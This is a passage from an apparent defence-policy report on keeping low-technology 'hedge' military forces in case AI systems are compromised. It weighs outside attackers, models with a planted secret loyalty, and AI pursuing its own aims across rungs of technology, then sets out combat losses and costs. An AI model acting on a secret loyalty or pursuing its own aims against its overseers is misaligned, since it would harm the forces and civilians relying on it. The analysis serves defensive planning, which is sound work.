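| Truck | Computer-controlled engine | Old diesel engine with mechanical fuel injection | Cut off fuel or spares |
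| Position of the guns | Satellite navigation | Surveying instruments and a printed map | Alter the data from which a new map is printed |
| Weather | Digital message from a weather unit | Balloon that soldiers track by eye | Send false readings by voice |
| Aiming calculations | Ballistic computer | Printed tables and a slide rule | Very little, if the tables are old |
| Communications | Digital radio | Field telephone or courier | Cut the wire or imitate a voice |
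| Target and order to fire | Targeting software at headquarters | An observer who can see the target | Deceive the observer or headquarters |

Software can enter at all nine steps. Soldiers do the work in the last five, from fixing the guns' position to receiving the order, and they can do it without computers if they have kept the instruments and practised. The first four depend on industry, so the battery can avoid software there only by using old stock. At 100 rounds per gun per day, six guns fire 18,000 shells in a month. Once the old stock runs out, the crew have to use what factories now produce with the help of software.

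Some of the remaining openings are minor. A workman with a gauge can detect a badly cut part, and test-firing a few shells from each lot should reveal any lot that is consistently bad. Mixing lots among the guns also keeps one bad lot from disabling the whole battery.

Shared information is more dangerous because it affects every gun in the same way. A crosswind pushes a shell sideways by roughly the wind speed multiplied by the extra time that air resistance adds to its flight. If a shell takes 45 seconds to land and would take 25 in a vacuum, a false report that leaves out a crosswind of 10 metres per second causes a miss of about 10 × 20 = 200 metres. All six guns would miss by the same distance in the same direction, even though none contains a computer. An observer can correct the error after the first few rounds, but a battery that fires at map coordinates without one may never detect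 it.

The last row describes the most serious way in, because none of the crew's precautions help if a corrupted AI system at headquarters has chosen the target. An observer with a telescope and a telephone line to the guns protects the battery better than any change to the guns, but only for targets the observer can see.

### What each rung removes

The next table shows what happens to each of the three threats at each rung down the ladder of technologies. It assumes the unit has moved all its own equipment to that rung.

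| Rung | Outside attacker using AI | Model with a secret loyalty | AI pursuing its own aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-directed systems | Not reduced | Not reduced | Not reduced |
| Networked systems with no AI on board | Barely reduced | Reduced somewhat: the model has to act from elsewhere | Reduced somewhat: the AI has to break in |
| Programmable computers behind an air gap | Reduced: somebody has to carry the code in | Reduced, unless a disloyal model wrote the software | Reduced: the AI needs a person to carry its code |
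| Fixed-function digital devices | Reduced a lot: the attacker has to tamper with hardware | Reduced a lot, unless a disloyal model designed the chip | Reduced a lot: the AI needs influence over a factory |
| Analogue electronics | Reduced a lot, though an enemy can often listen to the radios | Nearly gone from the equipment | Nearly gone from the equipment |
| Muscle and mechanical devices | Limited to bad parts, cut supplies and false orders | Limited to false orders from people who trust the model | Limited to bad parts, cut supplies and false orders |

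Much of the protection against an outside attacker comes from the air gap, and each further step down in technology adds less. The Defense Science Board's protected bombers would already have had the air gap's protection.

Protection against a secret loyalty depends at least as much on the age of a computer's software and chip designs as on whether the computer is connected to a network. A computer from the 1990s that still runs its original program can't contain a loyalty that a developer planted in a model in 2026, although it may be full of flaws that a hacker could use. A new air-gapped computer may have far fewer flaws and still carry the loyalty, if a disloyal model wrote its code and nobody checked that code independently. A hedge force that keeps digital equipment may therefore have to decide, for each system, whether it is more worried about hackers or secret loyalties.

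## How much fighting power is lost without networks and AI

Giving a unit simpler, less connected technology makes it harder to compromise but weaker in a fight. There seems to be no published trial of a fully analogue force against a modern one. The available comparisons cover single changes, such as removing the data link from a fighter or the guidance from a shell, and most leave plenty of other electronics in place.

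### Fighters with and without a data link

The most careful comparison comes from an exercise the US Air Force ran in the mid-1990s at the request of Congress. Pilots flew more than 12,000 training sorties in which F-15 fighters fought mock enemies. Some F-15s had only voice radio, while others also had Link 16, a jam-resistant data link that shows each pilot the aircraft that any of them has detected. The two groups were otherwise identical. An AWACS radar plane supported both, and the enemy pilots always had only voice radio. The fights ranged from two against two to eight against sixteen.

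RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, analysed the results in *Network-Centric Operations Case Study* (Gonzales, Hollywood and colleagues, 2005). The table gives the exchange ratio (enemy losses divided by own losses).

| Conditions | Voice radio only | Voice radio and Link 16 | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | 3.10 | 8.11 | 2.6 times |
| Night | 3.62 | 9.40 | 2.6 times |

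By day, the pilots with voice radio lost about 32 aircraft for every 100 they shot down, while those with Link 16 lost about 12.

RAND attributes the difference to how quickly pilots learn where other aircraft are. Over a voice channel, a controller can describe about three aircraft every ten seconds, and after ten seconds a jet has moved so far that the report is nearly useless. Link 16 has 128 time slots a second, each able to carry one aircraft's position. Pilots told RAND that this freed them to think about tactics. It also let wingmen attack instead of guarding their leader against enemies they couldn't see. The exchange ratios were measured, but this explanation is based on a model of one hypothetical engagement and interviews with a handful of pilots.

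The F-15s without Link 16 still won easily, but this is limited evidence for an analogue hedge because they had radar, guided missiles and an AWACS plane. Their enemy also lacked a data link, and a hedge force might face an enemy that has one. If Link 16 helped the enemy by the same factor of 2.6, the daytime ratio of 3.1 would fall to about 1.2, close to an even fight.

### The Stryker brigade

A companion RAND study from 2005 compared a light infantry brigade that relied mostly on voice radio with the Army's first Stryker brigade, an infantry unit that had wheeled armoured vehicles and networked digital maps. In training exercises that included an attack on a mock town, the light brigade lost about ten soldiers for each one the enemy lost, while the Stryker brigade lost about one. Stryker commanders also needed only three hours to plan and issue orders, compared with about 48 in the light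 brigade.

This tenfold improvement can't all be due to the network. The Stryker brigade had armoured vehicles, more infantry and its own reconnaissance unit with drones, and any of these would have saved lives in the same attack. The Link 16 exercise is much better evidence because only the link changed.

The network also performed less well in Iraq. Nextgov's *A rough ride for battlefield systems* (2005) describes a leaked Army report on the same brigade's digital command systems, which were slow, overheated and worked poorly together. In northern Iraq between 2003 and 2005, the 101st Airborne Division had only limited digital communications, while the two Stryker brigades that followed it had networks. Leadership, training and tactics mattered as much as networking. But those units were mostly trying to keep order, and a network may matter more in a battle between armies.

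### Bombs and shells per target

Guidance has a larger effect than networking, at least on paper. *Precision Guided Munitions and the New Era of Warfare*, by the air power historian Richard Hallion, gives the number of unguided 2,000-pound bombs needed for a 90 per cent chance of hitting a target of 60 by 100 feet. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a small American research group, gives the Gulf War figures for a target of the same size.

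| War | Bombs needed | Aircraft or sorties | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second World War | 9,070 | 3,024 | 3,300 feet |
| Korea | 1,100 | 550 | 1,000 feet |
| Vietnam | 176 | 44 | 400 feet |
| Gulf War, unguided | 30 | 8 | not given |
| Gulf War, laser-guided | 1 | 1 | not given |

The "typical miss" is the *circular error probable*, the distance from the target within which half the bombs land. Hallion's figures look like calculations rather than counts from real raids. Between Korea and Vietnam, the typical miss fell by a factor of 2.5 and the number of bombs by a factor of 6.25, which is exactly 2.5 squared. This is the expected geometric relationship, since bombs that miss by twice as much spread over four times the area. The numbers of aircraft are less certain. For the Second World War, the Project on Defense Alternatives gives 1,500 sorties, half of Hallion's figure, apparently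 because it assumes that each bomber carried twice as many bombs.

Most of the improvement in bombing accuracy came before laser guidance. Better aircraft and sights reduced the number of unguided bombs needed to hit a target from about 9,000 to 30, and laser guidance reduced it from 30 to one. But the Gulf War aircraft that needed only 30 aimed with digital computers. An air force that also gave up those computers would probably need at least 176 unguided bombs, the Vietnam figure, to match one laser-guided bomb.

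The enemy's defences also affect the comparison. Hallion says that aircraft with digital sights, flying low, could place an unguided bomb within 30 feet of a target. Iraqi guns and shoulder-fired missiles made flying that low too dangerous, and from above 15,000 feet the same aircraft could miss by 160 feet even when the pilot did everything right.

Results in real wars are less clear-cut than these calculations. GAO's *Operation Desert Storm* (1997) found no support for the claim that each laser-guided bomb destroys one target. On average, the Americans and their allies dropped 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided bombs on each target they destroyed. The F-117 stealth aircraft hit with between 41 and 60 per cent of its bombs, while the Pentagon had reported 80 per cent. Air & Space Forces Magazine replied that 2.2 guided weapons per destroyed target was still an enormous improvement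 on the 176 bombs per target in Vietnam. The figure of 2.2 weapons is hard to reconcile with GAO's 11 tons, perhaps because a target in GAO's count could be a whole site with several buildings to hit. Even on GAO's numbers, guided bombs have a large advantage over unguided ones.

Artillery shows a similar gap. In an essay for the Hoover Institution, the retired artilleryman Mike Combest compares ordinary 155-millimetre shells with Excalibur, a shell that steers itself by GPS. At maximum range, half of the ordinary shells land more than 250 metres from the target, while half of Excalibur shells land within 4 metres. Six howitzers firing 43 ordinary shells over half an hour would have a 57 per cent chance of destroying an enemy platoon of about 30 soldiers. One howitzer firing three Excaliburs would have a 95 per cent chance.

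Combest's comparison understates the difference because the two chances of success aren't equal. If each ordinary shell independently had the same small chance of success, the battery would need about 150 of them for a 95 per cent chance overall. In practice it might need more, because soldiers who survive the first shells will take cover.

The advantage depends on the target. Brady and Goethals (2019), in *A comparative analysis of contemporary 155 mm artillery projectiles*, simulated fire missions against an infantry platoon, a command post and a radar. They concluded that Excalibur is best for single points and small areas, but that ordinary shells are probably better for large areas. They assumed the number of shells per target, so the simulation can't confirm figures like Combest's.

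### When an enemy jams the guided weapon

A hedge is for emergencies, when the digital force may not be working properly either. The GPS-guided Excalibur artillery shell shows how much performance a digital weapon can lose. In 2014 DOT&E, the Pentagon's weapons-testing office, judged a newer version of the shell effective, with an error under 10 metres and 97 per cent reliability. Ukraine fired nearly 3,000 Excaliburs between December 2022 and August 2023, while Russia was learning to jam GPS. According to a New York Times report relayed by Kyiv Post, the share that hit fell from 55 per cent in January to 6 per cent in August. The cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million.

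The real decline may have been smaller or larger than the Ukrainian assessments suggest. The Washington Post, which obtained them in 2024, notes that the Ukrainians fired far fewer shells in the later months and didn't observe where many of them landed. Kyiv Post adds that crews may have entered inaccurate coordinates or skipped programming steps. Even so, Ukraine stopped using the shell and the United States stopped sending it.

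Combining these hit rates with Combest's figures gives a rough estimate of how jamming changes the choice. In this estimate, one Excalibur hit is enough to destroy the target, which is a generous assumption when the target is a platoon.

| Shell | Number for a 95% chance | Price of the shells |
|---|---|---|
| Excalibur at a 55% hit rate | 4 | $400,000 |
| Excalibur at a 6% hit rate | 49 | $4.9 million |
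| Ordinary shell | About 150 | $450,000 |

Before the jamming, the two types of shell cost about the same per target, and Excalibur needed far fewer guns and trucks. Afterwards, a battery still needed three times as many ordinary shells as Excaliburs, but the Excaliburs cost eleven times as much. Jamming therefore made the low-technology shell the better buy.

Other guided weapons performed better. The JDAM, a kit that turns an ordinary bomb into a GPS-guided one, normally lands within about 5 metres of its target, or 30 metres if it loses the signal and relies on motion sensors. In Ukraine some missed by as much as 1.2 kilometres. False satellite signals may have misled them, which can do more harm than having no signal. The manufacturer supplied a fix, and the hit rate was above 60 per cent for much of 2023. The GBU-39, another guided bomb, hit its target nearly 90 per cent of the time.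 Britain's Storm Shadow missile resisted jamming better because it also compares the ground below with a stored map.

Ukraine therefore had reason to keep several kinds of weapon, including crude ones. In January 2024 its commanders asked for M26 rockets because jamming can't affect them. These rockets are unguided and scatter small bombs over a wide area.

Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, estimated that a radio in Ukraine lasts about three months before it needs reprogramming or replacing, and that a new weapon is at its best for only about two weeks. A digital force needs regular updates to recover from jamming, so an army with an untrustworthy supplier would have to either accept its updates or fight with weapons that no longer work well.

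If AI compromise disabled only one army's guided shells, its gunners might need 150 shells to destroy a target that the enemy could destroy with four.

### A thousand targets in a day

In recent fighting, AI has had its largest effect on the speed of targeting. In the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran, Claude and Maven generated and prioritised roughly 1,000 targets, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The campaign reached 13,000 strikes in 38 days, and the rate has since risen to 5,000 targets in a day, according to Project Maven.

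A staff without AI could reach some of these numbers by working in advance or employing more people. Suppose a team needs four hours (an invented figure) to identify a target, check it and prepare the strike. A thousand targets in a day would then require about 167 teams working around the clock. But 13,000 strikes in 38 days average only about 340 a day, which would require 57 teams. Planners can also prepare files on air bases and factories years before a war. They can't do this for a missile launcher that moves every few hours, so a slow staff would lose the most against mobile targets.

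Staffs using AI may also be faster because they check targets less carefully. Kane and Chaudhry cite a +972 Magazine investigation of Lavender, an Israeli AI system that flagged some 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants. Officers reportedly spent about 20 seconds on each decision and estimated that a tenth of the identifications were wrong. Israel's military disputes parts of this account. If it is right, a staff that returned to careful human review would be slower partly because it had restored a safeguard against misidentification.

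In the only public test that directly compares Maven with people, from 2024, Maven correctly identified 60 per cent of objects and human analysts 84 per cent. In August 2026, Kane and Chaudhry called this the most recent public data and said that no outsider could know whether the gap had since closed or reversed. The test predates two years of rapid AI progress, so it is weak evidence about the current system.

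Targets per day is an incomplete measure because it leaves out mistakes. At the 2024 accuracy rates, if Maven examined 1,000 objects and analysts had time for only 500, Maven would identify 600 correctly and 400 wrongly, while the analysts would identify 420 correctly and 80 wrongly. The analysts would find 30 per cent fewer real targets but make 80 per cent fewer mistakes. If Maven now identifies 90 per cent correctly, it would get 900 right and only 100 wrong, and the slower method would have few advantages besides not depending on Maven.

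People also make targeting errors. A US strike on an Iranian school killed 156 people, and Kane and Chaudhry say the evidence so far points to outdated intelligence and disconnected databases rather than a discrete AI error. Analysts with paper files would be at least as likely to miss that a building's use had changed.

### Drones that steer themselves

A force without drones would lack what has become the main weapon in Ukraine. Army Technology, a trade publication, reported in 2025 that drones were causing 70 to 80 per cent of daily losses on both sides. Operators steer most of these drones by radio and often lose the signal in the last part of the flight, because of jamming or because the drone has dropped behind a hill.

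With AI guidance, the pilot chooses a target on the screen, and software on the drone then follows it without further instructions. Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) estimated in March 2025 that this raises the share of drones that hit from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. At the midpoints of those ranges, a unit would need about seven drones for each hit without AI and between one and two with it. The estimates come from practice in Ukraine, not a controlled trial, and hit rates probably vary a great deal with the jamming and the target.

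A drone that uses an onboard AI model to finish its attack is harder to jam, but the model could still have a secret loyalty. Both armies in Ukraine also use drones that unwind a thin optical fibre behind them. The pilot can steer these to the target without AI, and jamming doesn't affect the fibre. The fibre limits the drone's range and can snag or break, but it lets a hedge force keep some of the benefit of AI-guided drones.

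### Lanchester's square law

None of these comparisons shows how much larger a low-technology force would have to be to match a modern one. The English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed a way to calculate this during the First World War. Let A and B be the numbers of soldiers on the two sides, and let *a* and *b* be the rates at which one soldier on each side kills enemies. If everyone can shoot at everyone else, each side's losses depend on how many enemies are shooting:

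dA/dt = −bB  and  dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second gives aA dA = bB dB. Integrating this shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. The side with the larger starting value of aA² or bB² wins, so a force's fighting strength is proportional to the quality of its weapons and to the square of its numbers.

Suppose the enemy's weapons kill four times as fast, so *a* = 1 and *b* = 4. The two sides are evenly matched when A² = 4B², which means the force with the worse weapons needs twice as many soldiers.

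| Soldiers in the low-technology force | Result against 1,000 enemies if both fight to the end |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | The enemy wins with about 866 left |
| 1,500 | The enemy wins with about 661 left |
| 2,000 | Both sides are wiped out |
| 3,000 | The low-technology force wins with about 2,236 left |

Doubling its numbers makes the force equal in strength to its opponent, but it loses 2,000 people to kill 1,000. If the law held for the F-15s, a force without Link 16 would need about 1.6 times as many aircraft (the square root of 2.6) to match one with it.

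Under the square law, a hedge force with 5 per cent of the army's numbers and equally good weapons has only 0.25 per cent of the army's strength in an open battle (0.05 × 0.05). The earlier budget model treated fighting power as proportional to spending, so it overstates how strong a small hedge would be in such a battle. This applies to modern protected units as well as old-fashioned ones, but it matters less for a submarine whose job is to launch its missiles and hide.

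The square law fails when soldiers can't all see and shoot one another. If both sides fire blindly into an area, each side's losses also depend on how many of its own people are in it. In that case aA − bB stays constant, and the low-technology force needs four times the numbers instead of twice. The same ratio applies when the fighting consists of separate duels, as it might in a narrow street. The square law also assumes that nobody retreats, brings up reserves or runs out of ammunition.

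The historical evidence for the square law is mixed. In 1954 J. H. Engel showed that the law closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima, but later attempts to fit it to the battles of the Ardennes and Kursk did much worse.

A network helps an army meet the law's assumptions, since troops who share what they see can all fire at the same target. Soldiers with field telephones would find this harder, so twice as many of them may be too few for a fight in the open. But if they can still aim while hiding so well that the enemy has to fire blindly, the advantage moves towards them.

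### Biddle's case for cover and skill

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues that hiding and skill can matter more than equipment. In *Military Power* (2004), he describes what he calls the modern system, a set of methods that need no computers. Armies developed them in 1917 and 1918 to survive machine guns and artillery. Soldiers spread out and use the ground for cover. Small groups move on their own initiative while others fire to keep the enemy's heads down, and defenders arrange their positions in depth with reserves behind them.

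Biddle supports the argument with cases where predictions based on equipment or numbers would have been wrong. In March 1918 the Germans broke through the British lines with much the same weapons as in the preceding years of deadlock. In July 1944 the British attacked near Caen with more than 1,000 tanks and an enormous air bombardment, but a deep German defence stopped them.

Biddle concluded in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996) that advanced weapons are especially destructive against an unskilled enemy. He studied the 1991 Gulf War, in which American technology appeared to destroy the Iraqi army almost without loss. In computer simulations of one of the war's tank battles, 73 Easting, American losses rose sharply if the Americans lost their technological advantages, but also if the Iraqis stopped making mistakes such as failing to dig in properly.

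He found something similar in Afghanistan. Before Operation Anaconda in March 2002, the United States directed its surveillance systems at a battlefield of about ten kilometres by ten, but American troops found more than half of the al-Qaeda positions only after the ground fighting began.

Biddle's methods help the case for a hedge force, but they are difficult to learn, which makes the force harder to create. A hedge made up of reservists with old rifles would not benefit from them. A skilled enemy with drones can also use these methods, and then the difference in equipment matters again.

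Cheap drones may also have made hiding harder since Biddle wrote his book. Al-Qaeda fighters in 2002 had to avoid a limited number of expensive aircraft, whereas a soldier in Ukraine may have several drones overhead at any time. In *Back in the Trenches*, a 2023 Foreign Affairs essay, Biddle argued that the war in Ukraine looked less revolutionary than many people thought, because dispersed and dug-in troops still survived most of the fire aimed at them. Drones have become much more common since then, but CSIS's *Seven Contemporary Insights on the State of the Ukraine War* finds that they have complemented artillery, tanks and infantry without replacing them.

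Recent losses suggest that hiding works better for defenders than for attackers. Ukraine's defence minister, quoted by The Kyiv Independent, claimed that 35,203 Russian soldiers were killed or seriously wounded in April 2026, a month in which Russia gained 141 square kilometres. That is about 250 casualties per square kilometre, though the casualty figure comes from Russia's enemy. A low-technology force kept as a hedge would have similar trouble whenever it had to leave cover and advance, for example to retake an airfield.

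### Which jobs people can still do by hand

The loss also varies by function. Manual methods work best when the information is short and changes slowly, but air defence usually involves a lot of information that changes quickly. A voice channel that can report three aircraft every ten seconds needs 100 seconds to report the positions of 30 attacking drones. A drone flying at 50 metres per second travels 5 kilometres in that time, so gun crews could use the reports to know which way to look, but not to aim.

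Crews who find a target may also need more ammunition. According to the sellers' figures for the SA-3, an analogue battery would have to fire two to seven missiles to match one from the digital version.

The judgements in the table rest on the comparisons above and, for navigation and supply, on how armed forces worked before computers.

| Function | Manual method | Where it comes close | Where it cannot substitute |
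|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Sextant, compass and printed maps | Crossing an ocean or following known roads, where a small error does little harm | Guiding a missile to one building |
| Communication | Courier, field telephone or voice radio | Short orders to units that already know the plan | Sharing the positions of many fast-moving aircraft |
| Reconnaissance | Scouts and observers with telescopes | Watching a bridge or a short stretch of front | Searching a large area for targets that move every few hours |
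| Artillery | Observers, printed tables and many unguided shells | Large targets, or any target when the enemy is jamming guided shells | Hitting a single vehicle at long range with the first few shells |
| Air defence | Guns with optical sights, analogue radar and voice reports | A few slow drones or low-flying aircraft | Fast missiles and large raids |
| Supply | Paper records, fixed schedules and bigger stocks | Food, fuel and common ammunition for units that stay in place | Finding rare spare parts or redirecting supplies quickly across a large force |

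## What a hedge force would cost in money, people and industry

Nobody seems to have published a budget for a full analogue force. But the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) has calculated what existing American units cost to run, and those figures are enough to estimate the cost of a small hedge force.

According to CBO's *The U.S. Military's Force Structure* (2021), an active infantry brigade costs $576 million a year alone, and $2.9 billion with its supporting units and its share of overhead. In the earlier budget model, the hedge received 5 per cent of military spending, about $33 billion at the time. That would pay for eleven such brigades at the full cost, when the active Army had thirteen. The actual cost would be higher, because these figures are in 2021 dollars and exclude buying weapons.

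### Old missiles and new ones

The Minuteman III, America's land-based nuclear missile, shows how long a state can keep an old system going. The Air Force first deployed it in 1970 and expected it to last ten years. Running all 400 missiles costs $1.5 billion a year, or $4.2 billion with support and overhead, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

Air Force officials are considering whether to keep some Minuteman III missiles until 2050. GAO's *ICBM Modernization* (2025) describes ageing buildings, obsolete parts and manufacturers that have left the business. Officials quoted in Arms Control Today's *GAO* couldn't predict how the ground electronics, including diodes, resistors and capacitors, would age. Analogue equipment contains many such parts, so it would have the same problem even though it runs no software.

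The Pentagon estimates that Sentinel, the missile replacing the Minuteman, will cost more than $140 billion. That would pay to run the Minuteman for about 33 years, although Sentinel will also need crews and maintenance. In early 2024 the Air Force reported that Sentinel's cost had grown by 37 per cent, and later estimates were much higher. According to GAO, the Pentagon blamed the growth on an unrealistic schedule, an incomplete design and an "atrophied" missile industry.

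The Air Force had also planned to reuse the 450 old silos but then found them mostly unusable, partly because of asbestos (Korda and Knight-Boyle, 2025, *The Two-Hundred Billion Dollar Boondoggle*). The U.S. Air Force's *Delivering deterrence* defends digging new silos as avoiding the unpredictable cost of refitting 450 structures that all differ. In February, officials hoped to have a new cost estimate by December (Defense One, 2026, *Cost estimate for new Sentinel ICBM plan won't arrive until year's end*). On 5 December the programme was still waiting for the Pentagon to re-certify it for full development (Wolfe, 2026, *As Clock Ticks Down on 2026, Sentinel EMD Re-Certification Near, Official Says*).

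Sentinel is a very complicated weapon, and a new field telephone wouldn't go over budget in the same way. But a state that wanted simple new equipment might also find its old buildings unusable and the firms that once made such equipment closed.

Old computers are also a poor bargain because they are hard to maintain. In 2016 GAO found that the federal government was still using a 1970s IBM computer to coordinate nuclear forces, and that spare parts for it were hard to find. GAO also found that the government was spending about three-quarters of its computing budget on operating and maintaining existing systems, but that figure includes modern systems, so it doesn't show how much of the cost comes from age.

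### Parts, machinists and factories

A force can prepare for a supplier's closure by buying a lifetime's stock of parts. Suppose its guns need five new springs of a certain type each year, and the only maker is about to close. Over 30 years they will need 150 on average. If the springs break at random, the actual number will typically differ from this by about 12 (the square root of 150), so a stock of 175 would have about a 98% chance of being enough.

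Stockpiling spare parts works less well for complicated equipment, whose failures are harder to predict. *Defense Facts of Life* (Spinney, 1980) compared the maintenance records of American combat aircraft. From one half-year to another, repairs per flight ranged from 6.1 to 21.0 on the complex F-111 bomber and from 1.9 to 4.0 on the simpler A-7 attack aircraft. A cautious planner would have to stock parts for the worst half-year.

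The money for parts is also easy to cut in peacetime. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Readiness in a Downdraft* reports that the Air Force didn't fully fund aircraft spares in six of the seven years from 1991 to 1997. By then even the relatively young F-16 had fuel leaks that took a long time to fix. A hedge force that no commander expected to use would be an obvious place to cut spending on spares.

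Instead of keeping a large stock of parts, the force could make them by hand. Modern factories cut metal with computer-controlled tools, so the force would need its own manual lathes and machinists to run them. Fifty machinists would add only $6.3 million a year at $126,000 each, roughly the annual cost of an active infantry soldier. Keeping them in practice would be harder, because somebody would have to order handmade parts that an automated factory could supply more cheaply. The machinists would still need steel and electricity from industries that run on software.

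### Crews and fading skills

Automation has cut the number of sailors a warship needs. CBO counts 240 people for a Zumwalt-class destroyer and 350 for one of the smaller and older Arleigh Burke class. The Zumwalt still costs more to run, at $130 million a year compared with $81 million for the Arleigh Burke, perhaps because its fixed costs are spread over only three ships.

Hagerott wants technicians back in ships' control rooms. If the Navy added 20 sailors to each of the 72 Arleigh Burkes in CBO's count, it would need 1,440 more people, who would cost about $180 million a year at the same $126,000 per person. A ship designed for a small crew, like the Zumwalt, might not have enough bunks for the extra sailors.

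Simpler aircraft can need fewer people to maintain them. According to Spinney, each flight by an A-10, a simple ground-attack jet, took about 18 hours of maintenance work in 1979, compared with about 75 for the more complex F-111F. A hedge force would need more people to do the work of computers, but it might need fewer for repairs.

Those people also have to keep practising. In 1998 the psychologist Winfred Arthur and colleagues combined 53 studies of how well people retain skills. After more than a year without practice, performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person would then do worse than about 92 per cent of people fresh from training. Performance faded faster on mental tasks and those that require accuracy than on physical ones, which suggests that taking star sights and using gunnery tables would need especially regular practice.

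Tight budgets cut training time as well as spare parts. American fighter pilots flew about 16 hours a month in 1979, down from 26 in 1969. In an Air Force survey, fewer than a third of aircrew thought that 16 hours or less was enough to stay ready for combat. The Air Force was also losing experienced pilots, and Spinney observed that eight years' experience takes eight years to replace. A military that let its last manual gunners retire couldn't replace them quickly either, however much it spent.

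### Many simple weapons or a few complex ones

Franklin Spinney, an analyst in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, wrote a paper that became central to a dispute about whether American weapons had become too complicated. He belonged to a loose group of military reformers who held that many simple weapons would beat a few complex ones. The paper gives the share of each type of aircraft that could not do at least one of its main jobs at a given moment in 1979.

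| Aircraft | Complexity, in Spinney's rating | Not fully fit for its missions | Flying hours per maintenance event |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-10 | Low | 32.6% | 1.2 |
| A-7D | Medium | 38.6% | 0.9 |
| F-4E | Medium | 34.1% | 0.4 |
| F-111F | High | 36.9% | 0.3 |
| F-15 | High | 44.3% | 0.5 |
| F-111D | High | 65.6% | 0.2 |

The pattern is only rough, since the complex F-111F did better than the A-7D. The Air Force also judged the types by different standards. It counted an F-111D as fully fit without a radar warning receiver, having moved the F-111D's receivers to the F-111F, so the table if anything overstates the F-111D's fitness. Spinney warned that the figures describe peacetime and that maintenance crews learn to manipulate such statistics.

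His account of the F-15 is the most relevant to AI compromise. The fighter contained 45 electronic boxes that only a ground computer could test, and each box could be tested on only one of three computers. A test took about three hours on average, and in a typical month 28 per cent of the tests found nothing wrong. A squadron of 24 aircraft went to war with one set of the three computers and enough spare boxes for five days. An enemy who corrupted those computers could therefore have slowly grounded the squadron without attacking its aircraft.

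William Perry, then the Pentagon's head of research, favoured using better technology to offset the Soviet Union's larger numbers. He testified at a U.S. Senate subcommittee hearing on how complexity affected staffing and readiness. Others blamed the budget for poor readiness. *Shortchanging Military Readiness* (1983), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, says that fewer than 40 per cent of divisions, air squadrons and ships were fully or substantially ready for combat in 1980. It attributes this to cuts by Congress and to the Pentagon buying new weapons at the expense of spares and training. The second complaint is close to that of Spinney, who thought that expensive weapons squeezed the training budget.

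The Air Force later accepted much of the reformers' evidence but not their remedy, and tried to make complex weapons break less often. In September 1984 it gave reliability and ease of maintenance the same priority as cost, schedule and performance, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *More Sorties—Less Support*.

Higher readiness alone is too small an advantage to settle the dispute. Out of 100 aircraft of each type, about 67 A-10s and 56 F-15s would have been fully fit, which is about a fifth more A-10s. Under Lanchester's square law, fighters without the Link 16 data link needed about 60 per cent more aircraft to match those with it. The reformers' case therefore depends heavily on price. CBO puts the annual running cost, including support, at $680 million for twelve F-35s and $270 million for twelve F-16s. The same money runs 2.5 times as many F-16s, so under the square law each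 F-35 would have to be about six times as effective as an F-16 to justify its running cost.

Spinney said he was not against advanced technology, which he distinguished from complexity. The F-16 is cheaper than the F-35, but it is full of computers. The reformers' evidence therefore supports simpler and more numerous weapons, whether or not they run software.

### Estimate one: manual skills for everyone

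The American military has about 1.3 million people on active duty, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Budget Calls for More Airmen, Guardians in 2026*. If each of them spent eight hours a year training with maps, compasses and voice radio, and one in ten, such as gunners and navigators, spent another 40 hours doing their own job by hand, the total would be 15.6 million hours a year.

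An active infantry brigade costs $576 million a year and has 4,562 soldiers, or about $126,000 per soldier. That is $63 an hour over a 2,000-hour working year, so the programme would use about $980 million worth of time. The military already pays these people, so the programme would mostly take time from other training rather than require new spending.

The new spending would be much smaller, at about $163 million. If each class had 20 people and each instructor taught 1,000 hours a year, the programme would need 780 instructors, who would cost about $98 million. Maps, printed tables and instruments, at an assumed $50 per person, would add $65 million.

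The result depends mostly on how many hours each person needs. If everyone needed 40 hours a year, the time alone would be worth about $3.3 billion. Arthur's findings suggest that eight hours once a year may be too little for the harder skills.

### Estimate two: a light infantry brigade off the networks

The brigade would replace its data links and digital maps with voice radio, field telephones and paper. If it needed 300 more soldiers as messengers, clerks and observers, they would cost about $38 million a year. If the equipment cost $50 million and lasted ten years, it would add $5 million a year.

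It would also need a stock of ordinary shells. At the earlier rate of 18,000 a month per battery, three batteries would need 54,000 for a month of fighting. At $3,000 each, the price implied by the earlier comparison with Excalibur, these would cost $162 million, or about $8 million a year over 20 years.

| How the Army gets the brigade | Yearly cost of the brigade alone | With support and overhead |
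|---|---|---|
| Converts an existing active brigade | $51 million extra | $51 million extra |
| Adds a National Guard brigade | $200 million | $805 million |
| Adds an active brigade | $627 million | $2,968 million |

The cost depends far more on whether the Army adds a brigade or converts an existing one than on the brigade's equipment. Conversion looks very cheap, but it leaves the Army with one fewer modern brigade for ordinary wars. A new National Guard brigade, made up of part-time soldiers, costs about a quarter as much as an active one, but its members would have less time to practise skills that fade quickly. CBO cautions that overhead may not rise immediately when the military adds a unit, so the figures in the right-hand column may be too high at first.

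The $51 million also excludes any changes to the units that support the brigade. CBO counts 7,486 people in them, many more than in the brigade. If those units still relied on networked software to deliver its fuel and ammunition, and they failed, the brigade would soon fail too. Adding staff to them in the same proportion would cost roughly another $65 million a year.

### Estimate three: twenty protected bombers

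Twelve B-52s cost $275 million a year to run, or $810 million with support and overhead. For 20 aircraft the figures are $458 million and $1,350 million. The Air Force already pays this, so reserving existing bombers for emergencies would add only the cost of protecting them. If separate guards and mechanics raised the running cost of 20 aircraft by a quarter, they would add $115 million a year. If isolating and rebuilding the computers cost $50 million per aircraft, spread over ten years, that would add another $100 million a year.

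The total is $215 million a year, or about $2.2 billion over the decade. The ten-year total is similar to the Defense Science Board's 2013 estimate of more than $500 million a year for three to five years, although that estimate also covered submarines and the nuclear forces.

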